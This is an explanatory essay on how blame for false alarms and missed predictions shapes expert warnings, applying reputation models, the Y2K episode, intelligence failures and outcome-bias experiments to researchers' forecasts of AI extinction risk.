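# How blame for missed predictions changes expert advice on AI risk

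## What a missed prediction is and what blame can do to the next one

Governments and the public rely on experts to estimate how likely a disaster is. They often blame those experts when a predicted disaster does not happen, or when one happens that nobody predicted, and the blame can change what the experts and their successors are willing to say next. This problem is now pressing for artificial intelligence. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Other prominent researchers have given similar figures. Critics, including the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), replied that such people were crying wolf.

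### Forecasts, scenarios and warnings

A forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. A scenario describes what would happen if stated assumptions held, with no claim that they will. For example, an epidemiologist might calculate how many people would die if nobody changed their behaviour, and that calculation can be sound even if everybody stays at home the following week. A warning tells people that a harm is likely enough, and bad enough, to act on, so it involves weighing the harm against the burden of acting as well as estimating a probability. The warning threshold is the probability of harm above which an adviser chooses to warn.

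An audience can hear a warning in a number that the speaker meant as a forecast. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that inside a lab, a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside, who would never board a plane at those odds, increasingly hear a safety alarm.

It can be reasonable to warn of a disaster that is very unlikely. *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, uses the example of a shepherd. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, it is worth accepting up to ninety-nine false alarms to stop one attack, so the shepherd should call for help when the chance of an attack is at least 1%. A reader commented that the neighbours who answer the call have less to lose. Their ratio may be only 10 to 1, which gives a threshold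 of 10%. If one warning in twenty is followed by a real attack, the shepherd is right to keep calling and the neighbours are right to stay home, although nobody has lied or miscalculated. Some quarrels about crying wolf probably arise this way, with each side applying its own threshold and suspecting the other of bad faith.

### The four combinations

Once people have agreed which harmful event they are talking about, a warning (or the lack of one) can turn out in four ways.

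| | The harmful event happens | The harmful event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser warned** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Adviser did not warn** | Miss | Correct calm |

"Missed prediction" covers both false alarms and misses. A miss is also a false reassurance if experts or officials told people there was little to fear.

The Italian prosecution of scientists and an official after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 concerned a false reassurance, since residents had heard that there was little to fear and about 300 people died. In the pandemic cases, blame has mostly been for false alarms. Critics made that accusation against the World Health Organization over its 2009 swine flu alert and against the researchers who modelled COVID-19. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 is an exception, because critics said the organisation had raised the alarm too late, which is a miss.

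The false-alarm charges fit the table less neatly than the L'Aquila case does. Swine flu did spread around the world, and COVID-19 killed millions of people, but neither was as severe as many people thought the experts had predicted. Whether a warning was a false alarm depends on the event the experts warned of, and people who assign blame afterwards often decide for themselves what that event was.

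An adviser can reduce both misses and false alarms only by getting better information. With the same information, lowering the warning threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Blame for a miss should therefore push advisers to warn sooner, and blame for a false alarm should push them to warn later. Researchers who pool the two kinds of case may find that the effects cancel and wrongly conclude that blame has no effect.

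### Why a non-event seldom refutes a forecast

A forecast of 10% means that the event will probably not happen, so if it does not happen, the forecaster got the outcome they thought more likely. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Evaluating forecasts between those extremes takes many outcomes, which allow a check on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Condemning a 10% forecast because the event did not happen is an example of outcome bias, which means judging a forecast or decision by how things turned out rather than by what people could have known at the time.

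This affects warnings more than other forecasts. Warnings about very bad events are worth making even when the probability is low, so most of the events that people justifiably warn about never happen. *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* says that "if the person is right, the events still shouldn't happen". The essay concedes that a real alarmist could use the same defence to excuse any number of alarms, and it proposes collecting and scoring track records to address this.

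Scenarios raise a different problem, because an outcome tests a scenario only where its assumptions held. If a model estimates how many people will die without a change in behaviour, and behaviour then changes, the eventual death toll is weak evidence of whether the model was right. Critics can still ask whether the inputs were sensible, whether the model fits places where the assumptions roughly held, and whether the adviser chose assumptions that anyone had reason to expect.

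Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036, and until then the absence of a catastrophe cannot prove the forecast wrong. Quiet years still count a little. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, so a believer and a sceptic would both expect a single year to be uneventful. Early quiet years count for even less because the risk Hubinger has in mind comes from future systems. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low. A warning with no date can never be proved wrong, so it earns its author little credit.

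### Warnings that prevent the harm: the year 2000 bug

Sometimes a predicted harm doesn't happen because people acted on the warning. The usual example is the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, though it is a more awkward example than people who cite it tend to admit.

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems could not tell 2000 from 1900. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) recalled newspaper stories from the 1990s about coming power blackouts, water failures and vanished bank records. American government and business spent about $100 billion on preparations. Very little broke when 2000 arrived.

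The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which had overseen the preparations, took this as a success. Its report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), listed delayed Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies and hundreds of other faults, none of which caused serious disruption, and judged the spending necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin drew the opposite conclusion in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He argued that most of the money had been wasted and that a policy of "fix on failure", repairing faults as they appeared, would have been enough for all but a few critical systems.

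The two readings differ about what would have happened without the repairs, and the best evidence on that comes from places that made few of them. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems, but Quiggin found no sign that it suffered as a result. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared also reopened in January with few problems. The Senate Special Committee called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and suggested explanations including a burst of repairs in the last two months of 1999, pressure from multinational companies, and a temporary switch to manual operation. It also admitted that Americans had known little about how much other countries depended on computers.

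Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, made this last point against a market research firm's estimate that hype had cost the world $70 billion. Logan told Barton, writing in the *New Zealand Herald*, that the estimate rested on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended far less on technology. His objection is fair for Vietnam but weak for Italy, where computers were everywhere. As Quiggin points out, the standard account also implied that countries with the oldest machines should have fared worst.

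Quiggin seems to have the stronger argument about the size of the bill. By the committee's own figures, the projected failure rate for embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts and industrial equipment, fell from 2–3% in late 1998 and early 1999 to 0.001% after tests in the last quarter of 1999. But Italy did repair some critical systems, and Quiggin accepts that a vigorous effort on those made sense. The fault was real, but the forecast of its consequences was much too high. Even that conclusion required a comparison with less prepared countries, and a catastrophe that struck the whole world at once would leave no such country for comparison.

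### How much trust a false alarm should cost

People do learn something from a warning that comes to nothing. The question is how much. Take a listener who does not know which of two kinds of adviser is speaking. When the careful adviser says "10%", the event happens 10% of the time. When the alarmist says "10%", it happens 1% of the time. The listener starts at even odds, hears one "10%" warning, and then no event follows. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the answer:

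- If the adviser is careful, the chance of no event is 0.90. If the adviser is an alarmist, it is 0.99.
- Multiplying each by the starting belief of one half gives 0.450 for "careful, and no event" and 0.495 for "alarmist, and no event".
- The new belief that the adviser is careful is 0.450 ÷ (0.450 + 0.495) = 0.476, or about 48%.

One non-event should lower the listener's trust in the adviser by about two percentage points. Each independent non-event multiplies the odds that the adviser is careful by 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.909. Ten of them multiply the odds by 0.909^10, or 0.386. Odds of 0.386 to 1 mean the listener is about 28% sure that the adviser is careful (0.386 ÷ 1.386). The listener would need 31 non-events in a row to become 95% sure that the adviser is an alarmist.

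An event is much stronger evidence than a non-event. It is ten times as likely if the adviser is careful (0.10 against 0.01), so one event after ten non-events would raise the belief that the adviser is careful from 28% to about 79%.

This gives a benchmark for the cry-wolf effect, a fall in people's trust in warnings, or in their response to them, after false alarms. Some fall is reasonable, and a long run of false alarms ought to reduce trust a great deal. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, therefore has some reason to worry, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, about a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when AI of fully human generality arrives. But a listener who dismisses an adviser because a single 10% warning did not come true has overreacted badly.

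The calculation assumes that the ten events are independent, but warnings about the same AI catastrophe are not. If ten researchers each give 10% to the same event and it does not occur, the listener has seen one non-event and should end near 48%, not 28%. A researcher who repeats the figure every year for the same decade has also made something closer to one forecast than ten. If the predicted event is extinction, nobody would be left to credit the adviser if it happened. Any evidence of calibration has to come from the adviser's forecasts about more ordinary things, and skill at those may not carry over.

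### Hedging, silence and overcaution

Blame can lead experts to hedge, stay silent or be overcautious. Hedging is wording advice so vaguely, or with so many qualifiers, that no outcome could show it wrong. Silence is declining to advise, resigning, or keeping a judgement out of public view. *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* suggests, as a guess, that people who see real risks from AI are probably scared to voice them. Overcaution is warning, or advising burdensome precautions, at a lower probability than the burdens and benefits to the public justify. Blame for misses naturally causes overcaution, while blame for false alarms should tend to produce hedging and silence.

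Examples of advisers doing these things are easy to find, but it is hard to show that blame is the cause. Quiggin tries to show it for Y2K. Managers who proposed to fix systems only after they failed stood to gain modestly if they were right and faced blame if anything broke. Managers who recommended checking everything risked almost nothing, because they could credit the checking if nothing went wrong. If fear of blame drove the spending, it should have been heaviest where people sue most readily, and Quiggin argues that large official programmes were confined to English-speaking countries, whose courts rely more on private suits for damages.

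The design is good, but the result is suggestive at best. English-speaking countries also share news and ideas, which Quiggin gives as the other reason for the pattern. The Senate Special Committee also mentions analysts who believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per head as the United States, which would be hard to explain by the courts in English-speaking countries.

A stronger case that blame changes advice would show that the advice changed after the blame and not before it, and that similar advisers who escaped blame did not change theirs. It would also have to rule out learning, since an adviser who warns less often after several false alarms may have sensibly concluded that the danger was smaller than it looked. The most telling evidence is that advisers' public statements grow vaguer while their confidential estimates stay the same, because this shows that they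 have not changed their minds.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, alleges such a gap. Axios quotes him saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish a motive. Past blame for false alarms could produce such a gap, but so could an employer's commercial interests or a dislike of looking foolish.

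## Theories of advisers who fear blame

Economists and political scientists have described several ways fear of blame could make advisers' public statements differ from their beliefs. Most of these theories do not depend on the adviser being dishonest or foolish. They differ on whether the adviser ends up warning too much, warning too little or saying nothing useful.

### Blame and the warning threshold

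Imagine an adviser who thinks a harmful event has probability p and who must either warn or not. If the adviser warns and nothing happens, they suffer an amount of blame F for the false alarm. If they do not warn and the event happens, they suffer blame M for the miss. Correct warnings and correct calm bring no blame. The expected blame from warning is therefore (1 − p)F, and the expected blame from not warning is pM. An adviser who cares only about blame will warn when

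pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F/(F + M).

So the adviser's warning threshold is F/(F + M), where F is the blame for a false alarm and M is the blame for a miss. If a miss brings nine times as much blame as a false alarm (F = 1, M = 9), the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If a court then convicts an adviser over a miss and M rises to 99, the threshold falls to 1/100, or 1%. If instead a scandal over a false alarm raises F to 9 while M stays at 9, the threshold rises to 9/18, or 50%. With no change in what they know, an adviser who puts the risk at 5% will start warning after the conviction, and one who puts it at 30% will stop warning after the scandal.

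The best threshold for the public depends on other quantities. Suppose precautions cost C whether or not the event happens, and prevent a loss of L if it does. They are worth taking when pL > C, or when p is above C/L. If evacuating a town costs €10 million and would prevent €100 million of harm if the disaster happens, the public should want a warning when the probability is above 10%. The adviser with F = 1 and M = 9 has the same threshold. The two thresholds match only if F and M are in the same ratio as C and L − C (here 10 to 90), and critics and prosecutors have no particular reason to assign blame in that ratio.

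The mismatch can be expensive in either direction. After the prosecution, the adviser would be overcautious and call for an evacuation at a 2% risk, which would cost €10 million and prevent an average of €2 million of harm. After the scandal, the adviser would give no warning at a 40% risk, saving the €10 million but exposing the town to an average loss of €40 million.

The warning threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M. If everybody became ten times angrier about both kinds of error (F = 10, M = 90), the adviser would still warn at 10%, but might prefer to stop advising. Suppose they can decline to answer, losing fees and standing equivalent to 2 units of blame. In the original case (F = 1, M = 9), an adviser who follows the threshold never faces expected blame above 0.9, so they always answer. With F = 10 and M = 90, warning carries expected blame above 2 unless p is over 80%, and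 not warning does so unless p is under about 2%. In this model, the adviser therefore declines to answer whenever p is between about 2% and 80%.

The model also leaves out conscience. An adviser who gives some weight to the public's losses will have a threshold between the two. A more serious gap is that the model takes F and M as given, without explaining why anybody would blame an adviser more for one error than another. Economists who study reputation instead start by assuming that the audience is trying to learn whether the adviser is competent, or whether the adviser is biased.

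### Wanting to look competent

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, asked why company managers copy one another. In their model, a leader and then a follower decide whether to invest. Each manager is either smart, with useful private information, or dumb, with information that is only noise, and neither knows which they are. Employers see both decisions and the investment's outcome, then revise their opinion of each manager. They found that the follower sometimes copies the leader and ignores good information of their own.

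The model assumes that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. When two managers disagree, the market suspects that at least one of them is dumb, whereas two who are wrong together may just have been unlucky. The model therefore predicts that managers will conform. By the same logic, a scientist who privately doubts a panel's draft has a reason to sign it, whether the draft is alarming or reassuring.

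Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding does not require smart people to make the same mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein needed that assumption only because they also assumed one exact starting belief about whether the investment was good. With almost any other starting belief, the follower can have reason to herd even if everyone's errors are independent. Once the leader has invested, the investment is more likely to be good than bad, so a follower who declines it risks their reputation on the less likely outcome.

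The same pressure affects an adviser who works alone. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who receives private evidence, makes a report without any direct penalty for what it says ("cheap talk"), and wants only to look competent. The audience later sees what happened and compares it with the report. Under these conditions, honest reporting is usually not the expert's best strategy.

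An invented example shows why. Suppose good experts read the evidence correctly 90% of the time and poor ones 50%, and half of all experts are good. The average expert is then right 70% of the time, and experts report honestly only if the audience's starting estimate of the event is between 30% and 70%. Now suppose everyone puts the chance of a flood at 5%, and an expert sees alarming evidence. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to 11% (0.05 × 0.7 divided by 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3). A public that would act at 10% would want to know this. But there is still an 89% chance of no flood, so an expert who wants events to prove them right predicts no flood. The audience can foresee this, so it learns nothing from a calm report and stays at 5%.

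When evidence comes in many grades, experts can convey some of their information, but almost never all of it. They shade their reports towards what the audience already expects, because an extreme report looks like the product of bad evidence. In an earlier version, *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) found that an expert could credibly convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength. The expert could say that "the risk is higher than usual", for example, but could not credibly say whether it had risen by a tenth or tripled. This is close to hedging, although a statement about direction can still be wrong. Competition does not necessarily help, since adding rival experts with independent evidence left each expert's incentives unchanged in the 2006 model.

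The prediction weakens if experts know how good they are. Able experts hold extreme views more often, so stating an extreme view can advertise ability, and Ottaviani and Sørensen found an incentive to exaggerate in some versions of the model. The most confident experts then speak against the prevailing belief, while weaker ones sometimes go along with it. In a field test using stock analysts' careers, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (1998), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that older analysts strayed further from the consensus than younger ones.

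### Wanting to look unbiased

An audience may trust an expert's ability but suspect their motives. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies an adviser who shares the decision maker's aims but knows that other advisers do not. Its opening example is a social scientist who is not racist, has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy, and fears that a policy maker would think them racist for saying so.

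The model carries over to warnings easily. Suppose an official starts out 50% sure that an adviser is honest, and otherwise takes them for an alarmist who wants precautions whatever the evidence. The evidence is right 75% of the time, and disaster and no disaster are equally likely. The honest adviser reports the evidence and the alarmist always warns. Morris's formulas then give these results:

- If the adviser warns and the disaster happens, the official's belief that they are honest falls to 43%. An alarmist was certain to warn and an honest adviser had only a 75% chance of doing so (0.375 ÷ 0.875).
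- If the adviser warns and nothing happens, it falls to 20%.
- If the adviser says there is no danger, it rises to 100%, even if the disaster then happens, because an alarmist would never have said so.

A warning damages the adviser's reputation even when it proves right, so an honest adviser who expects the official to consult them again has a reason to withhold it. If honest advisers often withhold warnings, both calm reports and warnings convey little information. Morris showed that if the adviser cares enough about later decisions, the advice conveys no information.

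The adviser in this model wants the official to make good decisions in the future, and gives up some influence now to keep some for later. An adviser can reason this way without being vain or worried about a job. The advice stops conveying any information only when today's decision matters little compared with later ones. If today's decision is important enough, the honest adviser tells the truth and accepts the damage to their later influence.

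The direction of the distortion depends on which bias the audience suspects. Honest advisers warn too little when an official fears alarmists. When the official thinks scientists are covering for industry, reassurance looks suspicious, and honest advisers become overcautious. If the audience suspects both biases, Morris expects messages to cluster in the middle. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, found that in some circumstances unbiased experts take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputation, so the theory does not yield one general rule.

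Advisers can also avoid blame by staying silent. The economist Glenn Loury, whose earlier account of political correctness Morris built on, argues in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* that self-censorship can be an equilibrium among sincere people, each of whom has good reason to keep quiet given how listeners interpret those who speak.

### When the audience stops asking

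Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, described a market that collapses entirely because honest experts want to look honest. In their example, a car mechanic can tell whether a car needs a new engine or a tune-up, but the motorist can't. Some mechanics are crooks who replace every engine, so an honest mechanic who replaces a worn-out engine looks like a crook to the next customer. The honest mechanic therefore leans towards tune-ups. Motorists realise that they will not get a new engine even when they need one, and they stop coming.

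A warning resembles a mechanic's recommendation of a new engine in Ely and Välimäki's model, since both are expensive to follow and a bad adviser would make them too often. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) shows that the model's result depends on two conditions. Customers must be free to stay away, and anything the mechanic does that makes them want to come must carry some chance of looking like the work of a bad mechanic. The first condition often holds for expert advice, because governments are free to stop consulting scientists. The second is more doubtful, because an adviser can often publish the evidence for a warning, while a mechanic usually cannot prove that an engine was worn out. Ely and Välimäki also showed that the loss from reputational concerns is avoidable when everyone involved has long-run aims. This is a reason to expect less trouble when a ministry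 uses the same panel for decades than when the public hears from an expert once.

Limiting customers' memory does little to solve the problem. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, customers who remember only the last few periods avoid the collapse, but only because they never learn enough about the mechanic to change their decisions.

In *Reputation in Markets*, a lecture at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) grouped Morris with Ely and Välimäki under "bad reputation", in contrast to "good reputation" models, in which concern for reputation makes people work harder and produces better results. But concern for reputation also has benefits in Morris's model. It makes biased advisers behave better and helps the decision maker identify them, and for some parameter values these benefits outweigh the loss of honest advice. These papers therefore don't show that advisers should never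 be held responsible.

### Blame avoidance in politics

Political scientists approached the subject by studying politicians. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, leave difficult decisions to others and switch to popular positions. In a 2011 book quoted by Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), Christopher Hood divided the participants in a blame game into "blame makers" and "blame takers".

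Experts may be blamed for their own errors, and ministers may also shift blame onto them. Even an adviser who gives a sound warning may therefore fear blame, because a minister who ignored it may find it convenient to say it was unclear. Advisers can also use Weaver's blame-avoidance strategies. They can stay silent by keeping a question off a panel's agenda, or conform by joining the bandwagon.

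Voters' stronger reaction to losses would also explain why the simple threshold model can leave out credit for being right. But Miller and Reeves's *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* gives reason to doubt that people in public life do best by dodging blame. In its experiments about crises, citizens judged executives who accepted responsibility more favorably than those who deflected it, because accepting it improved citizens' view of their leadership. Accepting responsibility might not help a scientist, whom the public values more for being right than for leading.

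### American intelligence after September 2001

American intelligence agencies took heavy blame for a miss and then, within a few years, for a false alarm. Critics said the agencies had failed to piece together the evidence before the September 2001 attacks, and had then inferred too much from the evidence when they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) described a cycle they called "accountability ping-pong". An agency blamed for a miss lowers its warning threshold, produces false alarms, and gets a reputation for crying wolf. It then raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. They also named this the beta-shift cycle, because beta is the term for the threshold in signal detection theory, the statistical study of how people tell signals from noise.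 Blame can move beta back and forth for decades without improving d′ ("d prime"), the theory's measure of how well an analyst can tell dangerous cases from safe ones.

Tetlock and Mellers argue that blame probably makes improvement harder. Analysts spend their effort defending old judgements and working out what policy makers want to hear, and a clear record of past forecasts only gives critics more to attack. They also note that few politicians would admit to tolerating any chance of missing a radiological bomb. In the threshold formula, zero tolerance makes M infinite and the threshold zero, so the agencies would have to warn about everything. Tetlock and Mellers cite an account in which Vice President Dick Cheney would not tolerate even a 1% chance of a miss over Iraq's weapons. An adviser with F = 1 and M = 99 has the same 1% threshold.

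The agencies can also protect themselves by hedging. Tetlock and Mellers consider it rational for them to write estimates that are as "qualification-laden, open-ended, and nonfalsifiable" as they can get away with. They invent an estimate that no event could make embarrassing for its writer, which says that North Korea will "quite likely" go on making threats, although a new leader raises the possibility of a sharp turn towards either confrontation or conciliation. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean any probability from 10% to 90%, and that forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed can always say the event nearly happened or is still on its way.

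The agencies have given other reasons for avoiding numbers, including that numbers imply too much rigour and that probabilities do not apply to unique events. Tetlock and Mellers dismiss the first objection because a reader cannot tell whether "quite possible" means one in ten or seven in ten. They take the second more seriously, and answer that many forecasts about different events can be scored together.

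The American case is weaker evidence that blame changes advice than its fame suggests. Tetlock and Mellers describe the cycle as something that might happen, and they do not measure the agencies' thresholds before and after 2001. They also admit that nobody knows how accurate the agencies are. The two errors in a row fit the theory, but they would fit several others too. For example, pressure from policy makers could have produced the Iraq error, a concern raised in the later inquiries.

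Blame had a clearer effect on how the agencies were organised. Inquiries after 2001 pressed them to share data. In 2010 a soldier in Iraq copied thousands of confidential documents from a shared network and passed them to WikiLeaks. Critics had faulted the CIA for staying off that network.

### Where the theories conflict

The models make different predictions about the earlier example of an expert who privately thinks the chance of a flood has risen from 5% to 11%. The threshold model predicts a warning if courts have recently punished a missed prediction. Ottaviani and Sørensen's simple model predicts a calm report. In Morris's model, the report depends on whether the audience suspects alarmism or complacency, and in Scharfstein and Stein's, it depends on what the previous expert said.

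Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the audience. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's two-outcome example, the audience judges only competence, and it thinks no worse of an expert who missed a flood than of one who predicted a flood that never came. That seems reasonable for economic forecasters, but it is hard to believe that a town would judge experts this way after a flood had killed people. Where errors can kill people, the threshold model with a large M is probably the better guide. The models of competence fit better where the main concern is professional standing.

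The reputation models also assume that the audience reasons by Bayes' rule, understands the adviser's incentives and sees how things turned out. Such an audience would correct for the distortion, so after a prosecution it would take a warning to mean only "at least 1%". It would learn less than it could have, but it would not be systematically misled. A single false alarm would also barely reduce its trust. In the example of the careful adviser and the alarmist, one non-event lowered trust from 50% to 48%.

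Heavy blame after one non-event therefore suggests that real audiences reason differently. One likely cause is outcome bias, which psychologists have tested in experiments. Tetlock and Mellers add hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know that something happened to exaggerate how far they saw it coming. If audiences also fail to correct for advisers' incentives, the distortions will both mislead them and deprive them of information.

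The theories also differ on whether a high reputation protects an adviser. Unlike earlier models, *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of stock analysts, predicts that a high reputation reduces herding, because well-regarded people are penalized less for a bad outcome and have more confidence in their own information. If it is right, advisory bodies would get franker advice from people who already have strong reputations.

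These theories are harder to apply to a rare, one-off risk. Ottaviani and Sørensen's results are bleakest for rare events, because predicting that nothing will happen is nearly always safer. But their models assume that an outcome will eventually show whether the expert was right, and that may never happen with a warning about a distant or undated catastrophe. The models also assume that everyone starts from the same estimate. There is no such estimate for a new technology, so it is unclear whose view a conformist would follow. An adviser whose colleagues are alarmed but whose government is not faces pressure from both, and Loury sees having multiple audiences as itself a source of distortion.

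Morris's model gives more reason for hope about catastrophes, because an honest adviser in it speaks out when the present decision matters more than later ones. But decisions about a slow-building risk come one at a time, so a researcher may hold back this year to have more influence next year, when the danger will be closer, and then reason the same way again.

If extinction would leave nobody to assign blame, M is zero in the threshold model and the threshold F/(F + M) is 100%. An adviser moved only by fear of blame would then never warn of extinction, however likely it was. Researchers such as Hubinger do warn of it, so they must have another motive, which could be conscience or a wish for the approval of colleagues who share their fears.

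## Experiments on judging advisers and on answering for errors

The reputation models in the last section assume that the audience uses an outcome only to learn about the adviser. Psychologists and economists have tested how people actually judge, mostly by describing the same decision to all participants and varying only the outcome. They have also tested whether forecasters do better or worse when they know they must answer for their forecasts.

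### Judging after the event

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how a story ended judge that ending more probable than people who don't, even when asked to ignore what they know. Researchers have since studied this hindsight bias in two ways. They either ask people to estimate a probability, tell them the outcome and then ask them to recall their estimate, or tell them the outcome at the start and ask what they would have estimated. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias with both methods in a single experiment. They also found that people who already knew the outcome lowered their estimates when asked to judge from the earlier standpoint. An inquiry that asks people to judge from that standpoint may therefore get fairer answers.

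People do not always see an event as more obvious once they know the outcome, though. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable after learning the result. Yet they remembered their original expectations as 7.2 points closer to the outcome than they had been. After a disaster, then, some people will sincerely misremember having expected it and wonder why the experts did not.

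Outcome bias is a separate error, and the evidence for it is stronger. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave a series of medical decisions to 20 students, who rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people online. Each participant read about a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his doctor chose the operation, and it succeeded or failed. Participants rated the choice from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

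When the doctor chose, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient chose, it was 1.76 and 0.90. Bad luck lowered the expert's rating more than the layman's. These gaps are larger than those in the original study, where each student saw both outcomes and could remember their earlier rating.

Participants rated even the unlucky doctor's decision above zero, so they marked it down without condemning it. Most of them also thought outcomes should count, rating their importance above 4 out of 5 on average. But the bias persisted, at roughly three-fifths to four-fifths of its overall size, among those who said outcomes should not count. The outcome was no evidence about the quality of the decision here, because participants knew the 8% risk themselves. It can be good evidence when nobody knows how carefully someone made a decision.

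Nobody gained or lost anything from those ratings, but Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) used real money in *Why Blame?*. They paired students as agents and principals. The agent chose for the principal between a sure payment and a gamble, such as $9 for certain or a one-in-four chance of $30. The experimenters then rolled a four-sided die in front of everybody to determine what the gamble paid, or would have paid. Finally, the principal divided up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the agent and a random third student, and the experimenters kept any remainder.

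The agents had no control over the die, but the principals paid them according to how it landed. In the main experiment, with 304 students, agents who chose the gamble received $4.42 more when it won than when it lost, even after the researchers allowed for the principal's own winnings. Agents who chose the sure payment received $1.67 less when the gamble would have won, although the principal's income was the same either way. General disappointment does not explain this, because principals gave the third student more when they gave the agent less. Principals also rewarded good judgement, paying about 50 cents more for each extra dollar of expected value in the agent's choice.

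The effect was smaller but still present when another 250 students had to make these payments from their own money. The gap fell to $0.79 in one version and $1.07 in another for agents who chose the sure payment, and to $2.51 and $1.72 for those who gambled.

A sure payment when the gamble would have won is rather like a false alarm, since the principal gave something up for protection that turned out to be unnecessary, while a lost gamble is more like a miss. Across the three versions, luck changed an agent's pay by 1.6 to 3.2 times as much in the cases that resemble misses as in those that resemble false alarms. That fits the common view that a miss brings more blame than a false alarm. But every outcome was either a gain of a few dollars or nothing, and the figures combine praise for good luck with blame for bad luck.

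Gurdal and colleagues suggest that the principals were following a habit that makes sense elsewhere. If an employer cannot see how much effort someone puts in, paying for good results and withholding pay for bad ones gives that person a reason to try, even though some of the results are luck. A University of Melbourne summary of *Why Blame?* calls this a "dismal lesson", because keeping people careful may require holding them responsible for things they cannot control. The argument is weaker for advisers who can show their work. Gurdal and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people did not punish bad luck when they could see that the other person had made a sacrifice for them. An adviser who publishes the reasoning behind a warning might also avoid being blamed for bad luck, though neither set of experiments tested this.

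### Trust after false alarms

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist who published an early book on the cry-wolf effect in 1984, threatened volunteers with electric shocks and then cancelled the threat. Their physical reactions to the next threat were weaker. A weaker physical reaction does not necessarily mean that someone will ignore a warning, and later researchers have studied decisions in which people had something to lose.

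LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked students to decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid advised salting when the chance of freezing was above a threshold, which differed between groups, and some groups also saw the probability itself. The roads froze on 18 nights. The table gives results for about 350 students, with trust on a scale from 1 to 6.

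| Warning threshold | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust: warning only | Trust: warning and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust was generally higher where there were fewer false alarms, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but the differences were small. Students whose aid warned only at 40% trusted it more than those whose aid warned at 10%, but they were no more inclined to follow its advice, and both groups followed it less than students whose aid used a threshold in between. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

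Adding a probability to the warning did more. At the 20% threshold, it made students more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. Its effect on trust was weaker. Averaged over all four thresholds, trust was 2.74 with a probability and 2.49 without, a small but statistically significant difference. More than half the warnings were false alarms in every group, so the experiment could not show how people treat an aid that is usually right.

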